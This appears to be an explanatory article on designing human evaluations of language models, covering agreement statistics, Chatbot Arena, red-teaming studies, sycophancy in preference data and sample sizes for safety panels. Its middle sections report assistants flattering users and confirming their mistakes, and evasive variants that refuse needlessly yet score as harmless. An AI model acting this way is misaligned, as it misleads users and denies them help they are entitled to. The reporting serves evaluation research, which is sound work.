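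Deriu and colleagues also raise a problem that affects any large evaluation. Suppose A's answers are better in 2% of cases, B's are better in 1%, and the rest are ties. With enough judgements, A's lead will be statistically significant, though the choice of system makes no difference to users 97% of the time. If the organisers left out the ties, the Bradley-Terry model would give A odds of 2 to 1 of beating B, so they should report the share of ties alongside the scores.

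AI can also help the judges. When Zouhar and colleagues had an AI mark likely errors in advance, judges took an average of 52 seconds per passage, compared with 58 without the marks. The larger saving came from greater consistency, because about 2,000 assisted judgements ranked the systems as reliably as 2,500 unaided ones. Together, these savings would cut the work from about 40 hours to 29.

Judges could also skip the passages in which the AI found no errors, about 24% of the total. When people checked these passages, they marked no errors in 88% of them. Giving every such passage a perfect score changed the order of only one pair of systems.

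Judges who saw the AI's marks also found errors on their own. When Zouhar and colleagues planted errors that the AI had not marked, assisted judges marked 71% of them, compared with 56% for unaided judges. But assisted judges scored the translation with planted errors lower than the one without them in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% for unaided judges. Some assisted judges may have relied on the AI's marks when choosing a score. Zouhar and colleagues suggest using two different models to mark errors, to reduce the method's bias towards systems built on the same model as the assistant.

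### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena addresses the shortage of judgements by letting the public vote. Visitors write their own prompts and choose between two anonymous answers, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a leaderboard. With enough votes, even small differences in score can be distinguished from chance.

More votes don't make the model's assumptions true, however. Both systems in a comparison answer the same prompt, but prompts and visitors may differ between pairs. If A and B are compared mostly on programming questions, and B and C mostly on requests for poems, the indirect comparison of A with C mixes two kinds of quality. Visitors also decide for themselves whether to take part, so their tastes may not match those of a developer's intended users.

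Critics objected in 2025 that some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Publishing only the best result rewards luck as well as quality. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average.

Two of the 2026 studies give reasons for caution about overall votes, though neither examined Chatbot Arena. Hwang and colleagues found that their experts meant different things by a good report. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. The researchers recommend using overall preferences only to compare whole systems, and asking separately about any quality that matters.

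Anand and colleagues kept the scale of a public evaluation but controlled more of the conditions. They used a fixed set of sentences and admitted only listeners who could tell a clean recording from a degraded one. Each listener first gave an overall preference, which the software locked, and then compared the same two recordings on six specific qualities.

A program could predict the overall preference from those six answers in 86% of cases. Expressiveness and intelligibility had the most influence. Skipped words and invented sounds had less, which Anand and colleagues attribute to most of the systems already making few such mistakes. A system could therefore win the overall vote even if it occasionally drops the word "not", so a developer who cares about that error would have to count it separately.

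## What human panels measure when they judge safety-relevant behaviour

Suppose the developer now wants to know which of the twelve assistants is safest. The judges could pick the more harmful of two answers, check each answer against a written rule, or rate how dangerous it is. The choice of method probably matters more here than for translation, because people disagree about what counts as harmful and don't always recognise a harmful answer.

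### Choosing the more harmful answer

In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowd workers chat with assistants from the AI company Anthropic. The protocol was relative ranking with two outputs per screen. After each message, the worker saw two answers and chose one, which then became part of the conversation. Workers who wanted ordinary help chose the more helpful and honest answer, while red-teamers chose the more harmful one.

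The researchers compared snapshots of a model from different points in its training by having two snapshots each write one of the answers. They converted the win rates into Elo scores, which use the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model.

Workers decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 of the same pairs, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time. With two choices, that is a kappa of about 0.26. Bai and colleagues suspected that these pairs were harder than average.

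Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict. The researchers trained preference models, which predict which answer people will choose. A model trained mainly on choices about one of these qualities did much worse than chance at predicting choices about the other. If a developer asks only which answer to a dangerous request is better, each judge has to decide whether a polite refusal should beat a full answer.

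*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) compared twelve language models, covering four types in three sizes each. 324 crowd workers made 38,961 attempts to provoke harmful responses. After each conversation, the worker rated the attempt's success from 0 to 4.

Three other people then reviewed each of 1,000 conversations. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.32 for the four ratings. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. Some of the disagreement was about how bad an answer was, but agreement on whether the attack had succeeded was still only moderate.

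Whether larger variants were safer depended on the measure. One of the four types had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that a preference model scores highly. Larger variants of this type were clearly harder to provoke according to the preference model's scores, but size made no clear difference in the attackers' own ratings. The scores are weak evidence of improvement because training had explicitly maximised them. The attackers' ratings also have a weakness, because someone who has struggled with a very safe variant may count a small slip as a success.

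Both measures favoured variants that generated 16 answers and showed only the least harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues thought these variants tended to be harmless because they were evasive. A panel that judges only harm could therefore rank one of the least useful assistants first.

### One rule at a time

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, broke harm down into 23 rules for Sparrow, an assistant from the AI company DeepMind. The rules included not making threats, not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. A participant saw one rule, tried to make the assistant break it, and then judged whether it had. This resembles direct assessment, except that the participant decides whether a rule was broken instead of giving a score from 0 to 100.

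To test whether specific rules helped, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations. Participants targeted one specific rule in half of them and a general rule against harmful statements in the other half. Other judges then checked the conversations against all the rules. Two people judged each rule in each conversation, and to avoid fatigue, nobody judged more than five rules in the same conversation. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.53 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.59) for whether the assistant had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46) for whether it had broken the general one. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

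Part of the gain may come from giving judges a rule, so they don't have to decide for themselves what the assistant should do. A judge who sees nothing wrong with investment tips can still see that the assistant broke a rule against giving them. The judges then agree on whether the assistant broke the rule, even if they disagree about whether the rule is good.

Specific rules also led attackers to problems they might not have thought of, such as financial advice. But at least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at the general rule revealed harms that none of the specific rules covered, all involving misinformation or hazardous information. Developers would therefore benefit from keeping one general question alongside the specific ones.

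Neither kind of question catches a bias that shows up only across many answers. Glaese and colleagues give the example of an assistant that never insults women scientists but rarely mentions any when asked about notable scientists. Judges who see one answer at a time would pass each of them. Sparrow's training made it break its rules less often but raised its score on an automated test of stereotyping from 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 means no bias and 1 means always favouring the stereotype.

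### Reading the agreement figures

Some later studies report much higher agreement. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two people rated answers from six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They agreed perfectly on whether a model had refused. Kappa for whether the answer was harmful ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, depending on the model and language. In English, they disagreed about harm in 32 of 720 answers and about helpfulness in 69. A refusal is usually plain from the text, while harm and helpfulness need more interpretation. With only two judges, the study can't show whether a wider public would agree with them.

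In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated harmfulness on a five-point scale. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.799 across all models, but ranged from 0.534 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.818 for GPT-4o. They most often disagreed about whether an answer was a complete refusal or a harmless reply, the two lowest levels on the scale. That distinction hardly matters to a developer who only wants to find dangerous answers.

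A low figure for one model doesn't mean that the judges were careless with it. Measures such as kappa fall when nearly all the answers belong to one category. Suppose two judges label 100 answers from each of two invented assistants, and disagree on four answers from each:

| Assistant | Both say harmful | Both say safe | Disagree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often harmful | 48 | 48 | 4 | 0.92 |
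| Rarely harmful | 2 | 94 | 4 | 0.48 |

The judges agree on 96% of the answers in both rows, but for the safer assistant, they would agree on 92% by chance. Kappa may therefore fall as a developer's variants become safer, even if the judges work just as carefully. The number of disagreements is worth reporting alongside kappa.

### Noise and differences in values

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected unusually many judgements of each output. In one part of the study, 123 people in the US each judged the last answer in the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. Most of the questions asked whether the answer was unsafe in a particular way, for example because it spread misinformation, and judges could answer yes, no or unsure. If a judge answered "yes" to any of these questions, that judge's verdict was counted as unsafe.

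After the researchers removed 19 people for poor work, about 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The majority verdict differed from the in-house safety experts' label in 34% of the conversations.

In 30% of the conversations, the expert label was unsafe but the majority said safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. The labels alone don't show whether the experts spotted dangers that the public missed or applied company policies that the public doesn't share.

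Suppose 100 judges rate an answer about abortion, and 50 call it unsafe. Half of them may firmly believe that it is unsafe, or all of them may be unsure and answering almost at random. The average is 50% either way. If the developer asked the same people again a week later, the firm judges would repeat their verdicts and the unsure ones would change theirs about half the time. If n judges each rate an output r times, then

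variance of the average = V(values) / n + V(noise) / (n × r)

V(values) is the variance from lasting differences between judges, and V(noise) is the variance from errors that change from one occasion to the next. When each judge rates the output once, r is 1 and only the sum of the two matters. Adding judges reduces the effect of both on the average at the same rate, so the average can be precise even when judges are deeply divided. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

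Averages can also make very different assistants look alike. Version 4 might get unsafe votes from one judge in five on every answer, while version 9 gets unsafe votes from every judge on one answer in five, so both average 20%. A majority vote would separate them, but it would rate all of version 4's answers safe, even if all the unsafe votes came from people the answers insulted.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, studied such differences by asking 1,500 people born in 75 countries to rate answers from 21 models. Participants wrote their own prompts, many about values or controversial subjects. They saw up to four answers side by side and rated each on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. This method is close to RankME without a reference output.

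The ranking of models changed with the participants and the subject. Palm-2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than it did overall, and mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects but not when people could ask about anything.

Some of this movement is probably noise, because random samples of 100 people also changed the order of the top ten models considerably. The 1,246 people in this analysis had about 5.4 conversations each, so 100 people provide roughly 535 opening screens, each with four answers. Four answers make six pairs, which gives at most about 15 comparisons for each of the 210 pairs of models. A regional group of similar size could easily move a model several places even if its values were not distinctive.

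A panel's makeup can still affect people outside it. Kirk and colleagues used the US data to simulate panels of 100 people, each of which chose one model for everybody. Compared with representative panels, all-white panels seemed to choose better models for the population as a whole but worse ones for non-white people, a difference that the overall average alone would not show.

### Answers that please or mislead judges

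Judges can also agree and still prefer the wrong answer. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, though one click would have shown this. In the Sparrow study, many of the people asked to choose the best answer had never done the rule-checking task, so Glaese and colleagues warn that they may have picked rule-breaking answers without knowing it.

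Judging some answers requires expert knowledge. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that their crowd workers could evaluate instructions for building a bomb or making methamphetamine. A judge who doesn't know the relevant chemistry might rate a useless recipe as dangerous, or overlook the detail that makes another recipe work.

Showing sources can help judges assess factual claims. Sparrow displayed extracts from web pages next to its answers, and judges found 78% of its sourced answers plausible and supported by the extract. But an extract can be wrong, so these judgements don't establish that an answer is true.

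Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a particular problem for preference tests. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices.

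Sharma and colleagues found that no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user consistently had one of the largest effects, though truthful answers also had an advantage. People sometimes preferred a convincing answer that confirmed a user's mistake to one that corrected it.

But agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated valid claims from invalid ones in three sets of human preferences. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one than the reverse.

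| Claims in the conversation | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement was modest overall, and much of it occurred where agreement was appropriate. In Chatbot Arena, however, the preference was strongest in answers to invalid moral claims. In Community Alignment, people from five countries chose among four answers and slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the instructions and the choice of judges may explain the contrast, but the prompts and models also differed.

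Chatbot Arena's voters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, excluding pairs that were equally agreeable. If agreeableness caused this modest preference, it would be worth about 60 Elo points, which could affect a close ranking. OpenAI encountered this problem in 2025, when a GPT-4o update that had passed preference tests turned out to flatter users.

Preference tests can penalise caution too. Kirk and colleagues found that refusals significantly lowered an answer's score. Some of those refusals may have been unnecessary, so a developer should ask separately whether the assistant was right to refuse.

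### Checking automated graders against people

People can't read every output in a large safety evaluation, so researchers often have them check a sample while a program grades the rest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade 41,783 conversations for sycophancy. The model matched the majority label of three researchers on 275 of 299 test items (92%), and the label five experts had agreed on for 92 of another 99 (93%). The three researchers had discussed their disagreements before settling their labels, so the 92% figure doesn't show how well the model matches people who judge independently.

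In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), four researchers labelled 100 answers as safe or unsafe. They agreed with GPT-4 and with Llama Guard, a program that classifies unsafe text, about as much as they agreed with each other. But they followed Llama Guard's list of harms, so people with a different idea of harm might have agreed with it less.

Agreement on single answers also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. If unsafe answers are rare, a grader that wrongly flags a few per cent of safe ones may rank the variants mainly by how many false alarms each one triggers.

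*Safe RLHF* (2023) used both people and GPT-4 to compare successive versions of a model. For harmlessness, the last version led the starting model by 238 Elo points according to people and 268 according to GPT-4, which correspond to win rates of about 80% and 82%. For helpfulness, the leads were 364 and 245 points, or win rates of about 89% and 80%. GPT-4 came close to the human result on harmlessness but underestimated the gain in helpfulness. The first and last versions differ widely, so an automated grader that ranks them correctly might still put neighbouring versions in the wrong order.

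Bai and colleagues found that their preference model overestimated how much people would like later snapshots. Much of the error arose because the preference model had scored answers to stored prompts, while people held live conversations with the snapshots. A developer should therefore check an automated grader on the same kind of conversations the panel will judge.

### The number of systems

None of these safety studies varied the number of systems while keeping everything else the same. Ganguli and colleagues used twelve variants throughout, Kirk and colleagues used 21 models, and Aroyo and colleagues studied a single chatbot. Differences in agreement from one study to another therefore can't show whether safety judgements get worse when an evaluation includes more systems.

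In Ganguli and colleagues' study, judges saw two answers from the same variant on each screen, so the ranking of the twelve variants depended on separate conversations rather than side-by-side comparisons. The number of attempted attacks per variant ranged from 1,151 to 17,739. About 50 people made 80% of the attempts, and some were much better at it than others. Allowing for these differences didn't significantly change the main results, but a smaller panel could easily give one variant the most skilful attackers.

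Bai and colleagues note that differences in Elo scores may not add up across a chain of comparisons. If A leads B by 2 units on their preference model's scale and B leads C by 2, they expect A's real lead over C to be less than 4. A developer who compares each checkpoint only with the previous one could overestimate the total improvement, and should also have judges compare the oldest and newest directly.

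## Planning a safety panel for many model variants

Suppose the developer now has 24 versions instead of twelve, and each gives a dangerous answer, such as instructions for a harmful home remedy, about 1% of the time. Twelve judges can work ten hours each. If an answer of about 200 words takes a minute to read and judge, the panel can complete 7,200 readings, or 300 per version. The panel is hypothetical, and its figures are calculated from assumed rates using standard formulas.

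### What 7,200 readings yield

If judges compare answers in pairs, 7,200 readings make 3,600 screens. Both answers are harmless on 0.99 × 0.99 = 98% of them. The remaining 72 or so screens are spread over 276 pairs of variants, so about 77% of the pairs never have a screen with a dangerous answer. If judges have to pick a winner on every screen, they will mostly rank the variants on tone or length.

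Allowing ties solves that problem but makes the results easy to misread. In *SEDATE* (2026), people compared 70 pairs of answers, and the researchers' safety method tied with or beat the best alternative on 76% of prompts. When a behaviour is rare, almost any variant does well on this measure. If one variant fails on 2% of prompts and another fails on 1%, the first still ties with or beats the second on 98% of prompts. Even a correct ranking wouldn't show whether the best variant is safe enough to release.

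Rank-based magnitude estimation can show whether an answer is worse than an acceptable reference, but averaging the scores hides rare failures, as it does in direct assessment. Suppose harmless answers average 80 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 15, and dangerous ones get 10. A variant that fails 2% of the time averages only 0.7 points less than one that fails 1% of the time. With 300 scores for each variant, the standard error of that difference is 1.4 points. The developer would do better to set a pass mark and count the answers below it.

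If none of a variant's n answers fails, the highest failure rate that is still plausible comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a developer who finds no failures in 300 answers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report no complications. If three of the 300 answers fail, the expected number at a rate of 1%, the 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%.

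Real panels can be much smaller. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) used 30 prompts per model to compare three variants. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses would appear at least once in only 26% of samples that size, though failures were presumably more common here because the prompts came from safety benchmarks.

The rule of three is a poor way to compare variants. A variant with no failures in 100 answers has an upper limit of 3% on its failure rate, while one with a single failure in 1,000 answers has a limit of about 0.5%, mainly because it was tested more. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule to compare options can produce incoherent assessments.

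The rule assumes that the answers are independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that many safety prompts are rewordings of a few templates, so a model that passes one will probably pass the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If 300 prompts come from 30 templates and ρ is 0.1, they count as about 158, and a clean result rules out only rates above roughly 2%.

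The developer also has to decide whether to count prompts or answers. For its Claude 2 model, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had at least one answer more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur notes that readers can't tell from this how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, which is the figure that matters to users.

### Telling 1% from 2%

Comparing two failure rates takes far more answers than showing that one rate is low. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the usual formula for the number needed from each variant:

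n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. For rates of 1% and 2%, n is about 2,300 answers per variant. For 24 variants, that is roughly 55,000 readings, or 77 hours per judge instead of ten. With 300 answers per variant, the power to tell 1% from 2% is only about 17%, though 300 answers are enough to tell 1% from 5%. Kaur calculates that telling 1% from 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per model.

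Giving every variant the same prompts can reduce these numbers. If half of the better variant's failures occur on prompts where the other variant also fails, the 2,300 falls to about 1,560. If their failures are unrelated, using the same prompts doesn't reduce the number.

Some failures are too rare for any panel to study. If a variant fails once in 10,000 answers, Kaur's figures imply that finding no failures is weak evidence of safety unless the panel reads at least about 30,000 answers, which would take 500 hours for that variant alone. At that rate, an assistant that gives a million answers a day would fail about 100 times a day. *PosteriorBench* (2026) makes the same point about behaviours that never appear in testing.

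Researchers are developing automated methods to estimate how often models produce rare harmful outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that sampling repeatedly from apparently safe models produced harmful answers to many more prompts than sampling once, and proposed a way to estimate the small probabilities of such answers with less computation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts rare behaviour by extrapolating from the prompts most likely to provoke it.

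### The luckiest of 24

Suppose the developer tests each variant against the released version at the 5% level, and none really differs from it. If the 24 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Because the tests share a baseline, the chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

Bonferroni's correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here to about 0.2%. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from 2% then takes about 4,500 answers per variant instead of 2,300. Testing all 276 pairs would take about 6,200, so it is better to plan a comparison with one baseline. Holm's correction is less conservative. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/24, the next with 0.05/23 and so on, and stops at the first that isn't significant.

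Corrected tests don't remove the bias in the winner's score. Among 24 equally good variants, the one with the best score will appear about two standard errors better than it is. With 2,300 answers each and a true rate of 1%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, so the winner's measured rate will typically be about 0.6%.

Smaller samples make identical variants look more different. With 300 answers each, there is a 70% chance that at least one of the 24 identical variants has no failures, while the one with the most failures will usually have six or more. A developer might then pick the one with no failures and use the rule of three to claim that its failure rate is below 1%. That claim would be unjustified, because the rule applies to a variant chosen before the results are known.

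In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in automatically scored benchmarks. When they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half, the leader's score was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they estimated that the two leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. They couldn't clearly separate the top 13 of the 173 models.

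They correct the bias by drawing many smaller samples of the tasks and ranking the models again in each. The winner of a sample usually scores higher in that sample than on the full set. They average this excess, scale it down because the full set has more tasks, and subtract the result from the leader's score. In the split-half test, this reduced the leader's error to 0.73 points. The correction worked less well when the real differences between models were about as large as the noise, which is likely with variants of one model.

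A developer who tests one checkpoint at a time and keeps each apparent improvement has a similar problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a candidate that is truly worse than the current version by one standard error. If it is accepted by chance, its measured result is on average 1.53 standard errors better than its true performance, so it looks like an improvement.

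The simplest remedy is to judge the chosen variant again on a fresh sample and ignore its earlier score. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that separating selection from estimation brought the bias close to zero but left less data for each step. The bias was largest when samples were small and the options were nearly equal. Correcting the bias was usually unnecessary when one option was clearly best.

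### A plan in stages

The same 7,200 readings go further if the developer doesn't treat all 24 variants equally to the end:

| Stage | Systems | Material | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Mixed examples | The same 40 answers for all 12 judges | 480 |
| Screening | 24 variants | 150 targeted prompts | 3,600 |
| Head-to-head | 3 finalists and the released version | 260 new targeted prompts | 1,040 |
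| Confirmation | The chosen variant | 1,500 new ordinary prompts | 1,500 |
| Second readings | Any | Answers flagged as dangerous | 580 |

**Calibration.** The 40 shared answers should include some that are clearly dangerous and some just above and below the pass mark. The developer settles the verdicts on them beforehand and shows a few of them again at the start of later sessions. This helps judges keep the same standard from week to week, so that version 25's results remain comparable with earlier ones.

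They also show how many dangerous answers the judges miss. If the judges miss a fifth, finding no dangerous answers among 300 rules out only rates above 1.25%. In *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), people recognised about 97% of unsafe spoken dialogues, but 100 of the 160 dialogues were unsafe. Judges who see only one dangerous answer in a hundred may be less alert.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) also compared judgements with and without calibration in a pilot where people tried to make assistants break their rules. Without calibration, there were 185 violations, 445 non-violations and 111 answers of "unable to determine". The 267 calibrated judgements were 49 violations and 218 non-violations. Calibration may have made judges much less unsure, but the sets differ in size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

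With a **pass mark**, judges rate each answer on a short scale with a cut-off between safe and unsafe. OpenAI researchers did this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Three to five reviewers saw two answers together but rated the safety of each from 0 to 3, with 2 or above counting as safe. Judges can therefore give each answer an absolute rating even when they see two side by side.

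A cut-off also avoids disagreements over degrees of harm. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), people and an AI judge agreed more on whether something was safe or unsafe than on its five-point rating. Kappa rose from 0.70 on the five-point scale to 0.84 on the two-way choice in Hindi, and from 0.82 to 0.89 in Bengali.

To keep the screening fair, all 24 variants answer the same prompts, and one judge rates all 24 answers to a given prompt. Three answers per screen is a reasonable starting point for answers this short. Each prompt then fills eight screens and takes the judge about 24 minutes.

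Targeted prompts make the small sample useful. Suppose they raise every variant's failure rate tenfold. Telling a 10% failure rate from a 20% one takes about 200 answers per variant, compared with 2,300 for 1% and 2%. If one variant fails half as often as the other 23, it reaches the final three about 85% of the time with 150 targeted prompts per variant, but only about 38% of the time with 300 ordinary prompts.

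But the tenfold increase might differ between variants, and a failure rate on targeted prompts isn't the rate users will experience. Kaur found that prompts in two widely used safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to real users' queries.

A prompt that nearly always works is also of little use. In one of Kaur's examples, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, even five failures in a row raise the odds by less than that. Each trial is a complete attack, so if a tester sends a hundred messages and adapts each to the last reply, they count as one trial.

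**Head-to-head.** The developer now compares three finalists with the released version on new prompts, so luck in the screening stage can't carry over. This requires three planned tests instead of 24. With 260 answers from each system, the chance of distinguishing a 10% rate from a 20% rate is about 80%, even after Bonferroni's correction. Two answers per screen are enough. After rating the safety of both answers, the judges should also say which one better balances safety and helpfulness, as OpenAI's reviewers did, because a variant that refuses everything could otherwise win.

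**Confirmation.** The developer tests only the chosen variant on 1,500 ordinary prompts, which should resemble real use. If the developer wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the variant can fail on at most eight of them. A variant with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 4% of the time, one with a rate of 0.5% about two-thirds of the time, and one with a rate of 0.3% about 96% of the time. If every variant fails 1% of the time, the developer will probably release none of them, which is the right outcome. Testing a second finalist after the first fails roughly doubles the chance of approving an unsafe one.

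**Second readings.** Reading each answer only once lets a panel cover the most prompts with a given number of readings, but false alarms matter when failures are rare. If judges wrongly flag 1% of harmless answers, about half of the flags on ordinary prompts will be wrong. If the finalists and the released version fail on about 10% of targeted prompts, as the variants do in screening, the whole plan should produce about 535 flags, which is few enough to give each flagged answer a second reading.

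### Letting a program read first

A program can check far more answers than a panel can. Suppose it checks 10,000 ordinary answers from each of 24 variants, catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag about 6,900 of the 240,000 answers, which is few enough for the panel to read them all.

But the program will also miss 240 dangerous answers among the roughly 233,000 it passes. The panel would have fewer than 300 readings left to check the passed answers. A random sample of that size has only about a one-in-four chance of including even one dangerous answer. If it included none, the rate of dangerous answers among those passed could still be about 1%, as high as the original failure rate.

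The program's misses can also change the ranking. If it catches 95% of version 3's dangerous answers but 70% of version 4's, perhaps because version 4 words them more politely, true rates of 1.0% and 1.2% would be measured as 0.95% and 0.84%, making version 4 look safer than version 3. The developer should therefore plant known dangerous answers written in each variant's style to measure how many the program misses, and have people read more of the answers it nearly flagged.

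Recent government guidance supports using programs this way. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It also suggests using automated tests for screening, alongside periodic human review. However, it excludes red-teaming and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, both of which this panel needs. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a 2026 draft that also focuses on automated tests. A developer working out the details of a human safety panel still has to rely mainly on individual studies.

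### What the judges have to read

Screening answers with a program first can increase the number of dangerous ones each judge reads. If the panel read 300 ordinary answers from each variant, it would see about 72 dangerous ones, or six per judge. The 6,900 flagged answers would contain 2,160 dangerous ones, or 180 per judge, because the program has removed most of the harmless answers. Under the staged plan, each judge would read about 80, counting second readings.

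Descriptions of sexual violence or self-harm might upset judges, though a bad home remedy is unlikely to upset many. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes the precautions taken when people reviewed a set of prompts, half of them harmful. The researchers accepted only people with experience in fields such as AI safety or content moderation. Participants first read a warning that listed the kinds of harm, then saw at most 40 prompts in about half an hour. They could take breaks, skip any prompt or quit.

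Each judge's ten hours could be split into 20 half-hour sittings, each long enough for one prompt's 24 answers at one minute per answer. It would be sensible to spread the sittings over several weeks and to keep the most disturbing subjects for judges who have agreed to read them. Using only experienced judges has a drawback, since their idea of harm may differ from that of ordinary users.

Judges will probably skip the worst answers most often, so leaving skipped answers out of the count could make the most harmful variant look safer than it is. The developer should pass each skipped answer to another judge who is willing to read it, and report how many answers remain unread for each variant.

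Sometimes a harmless task can stand in for a dangerous one. In NIST's pilot, testers tried to make an assistant reveal the plots of television series, as a substitute for private or dangerous information. Such a task is useful for training judges and doesn't expose them to harmful material. But developers train models specifically to refuse dangerous requests, so a variant that keeps a plot secret might still give out a harmful recipe. The final stages should therefore test the real behaviour.
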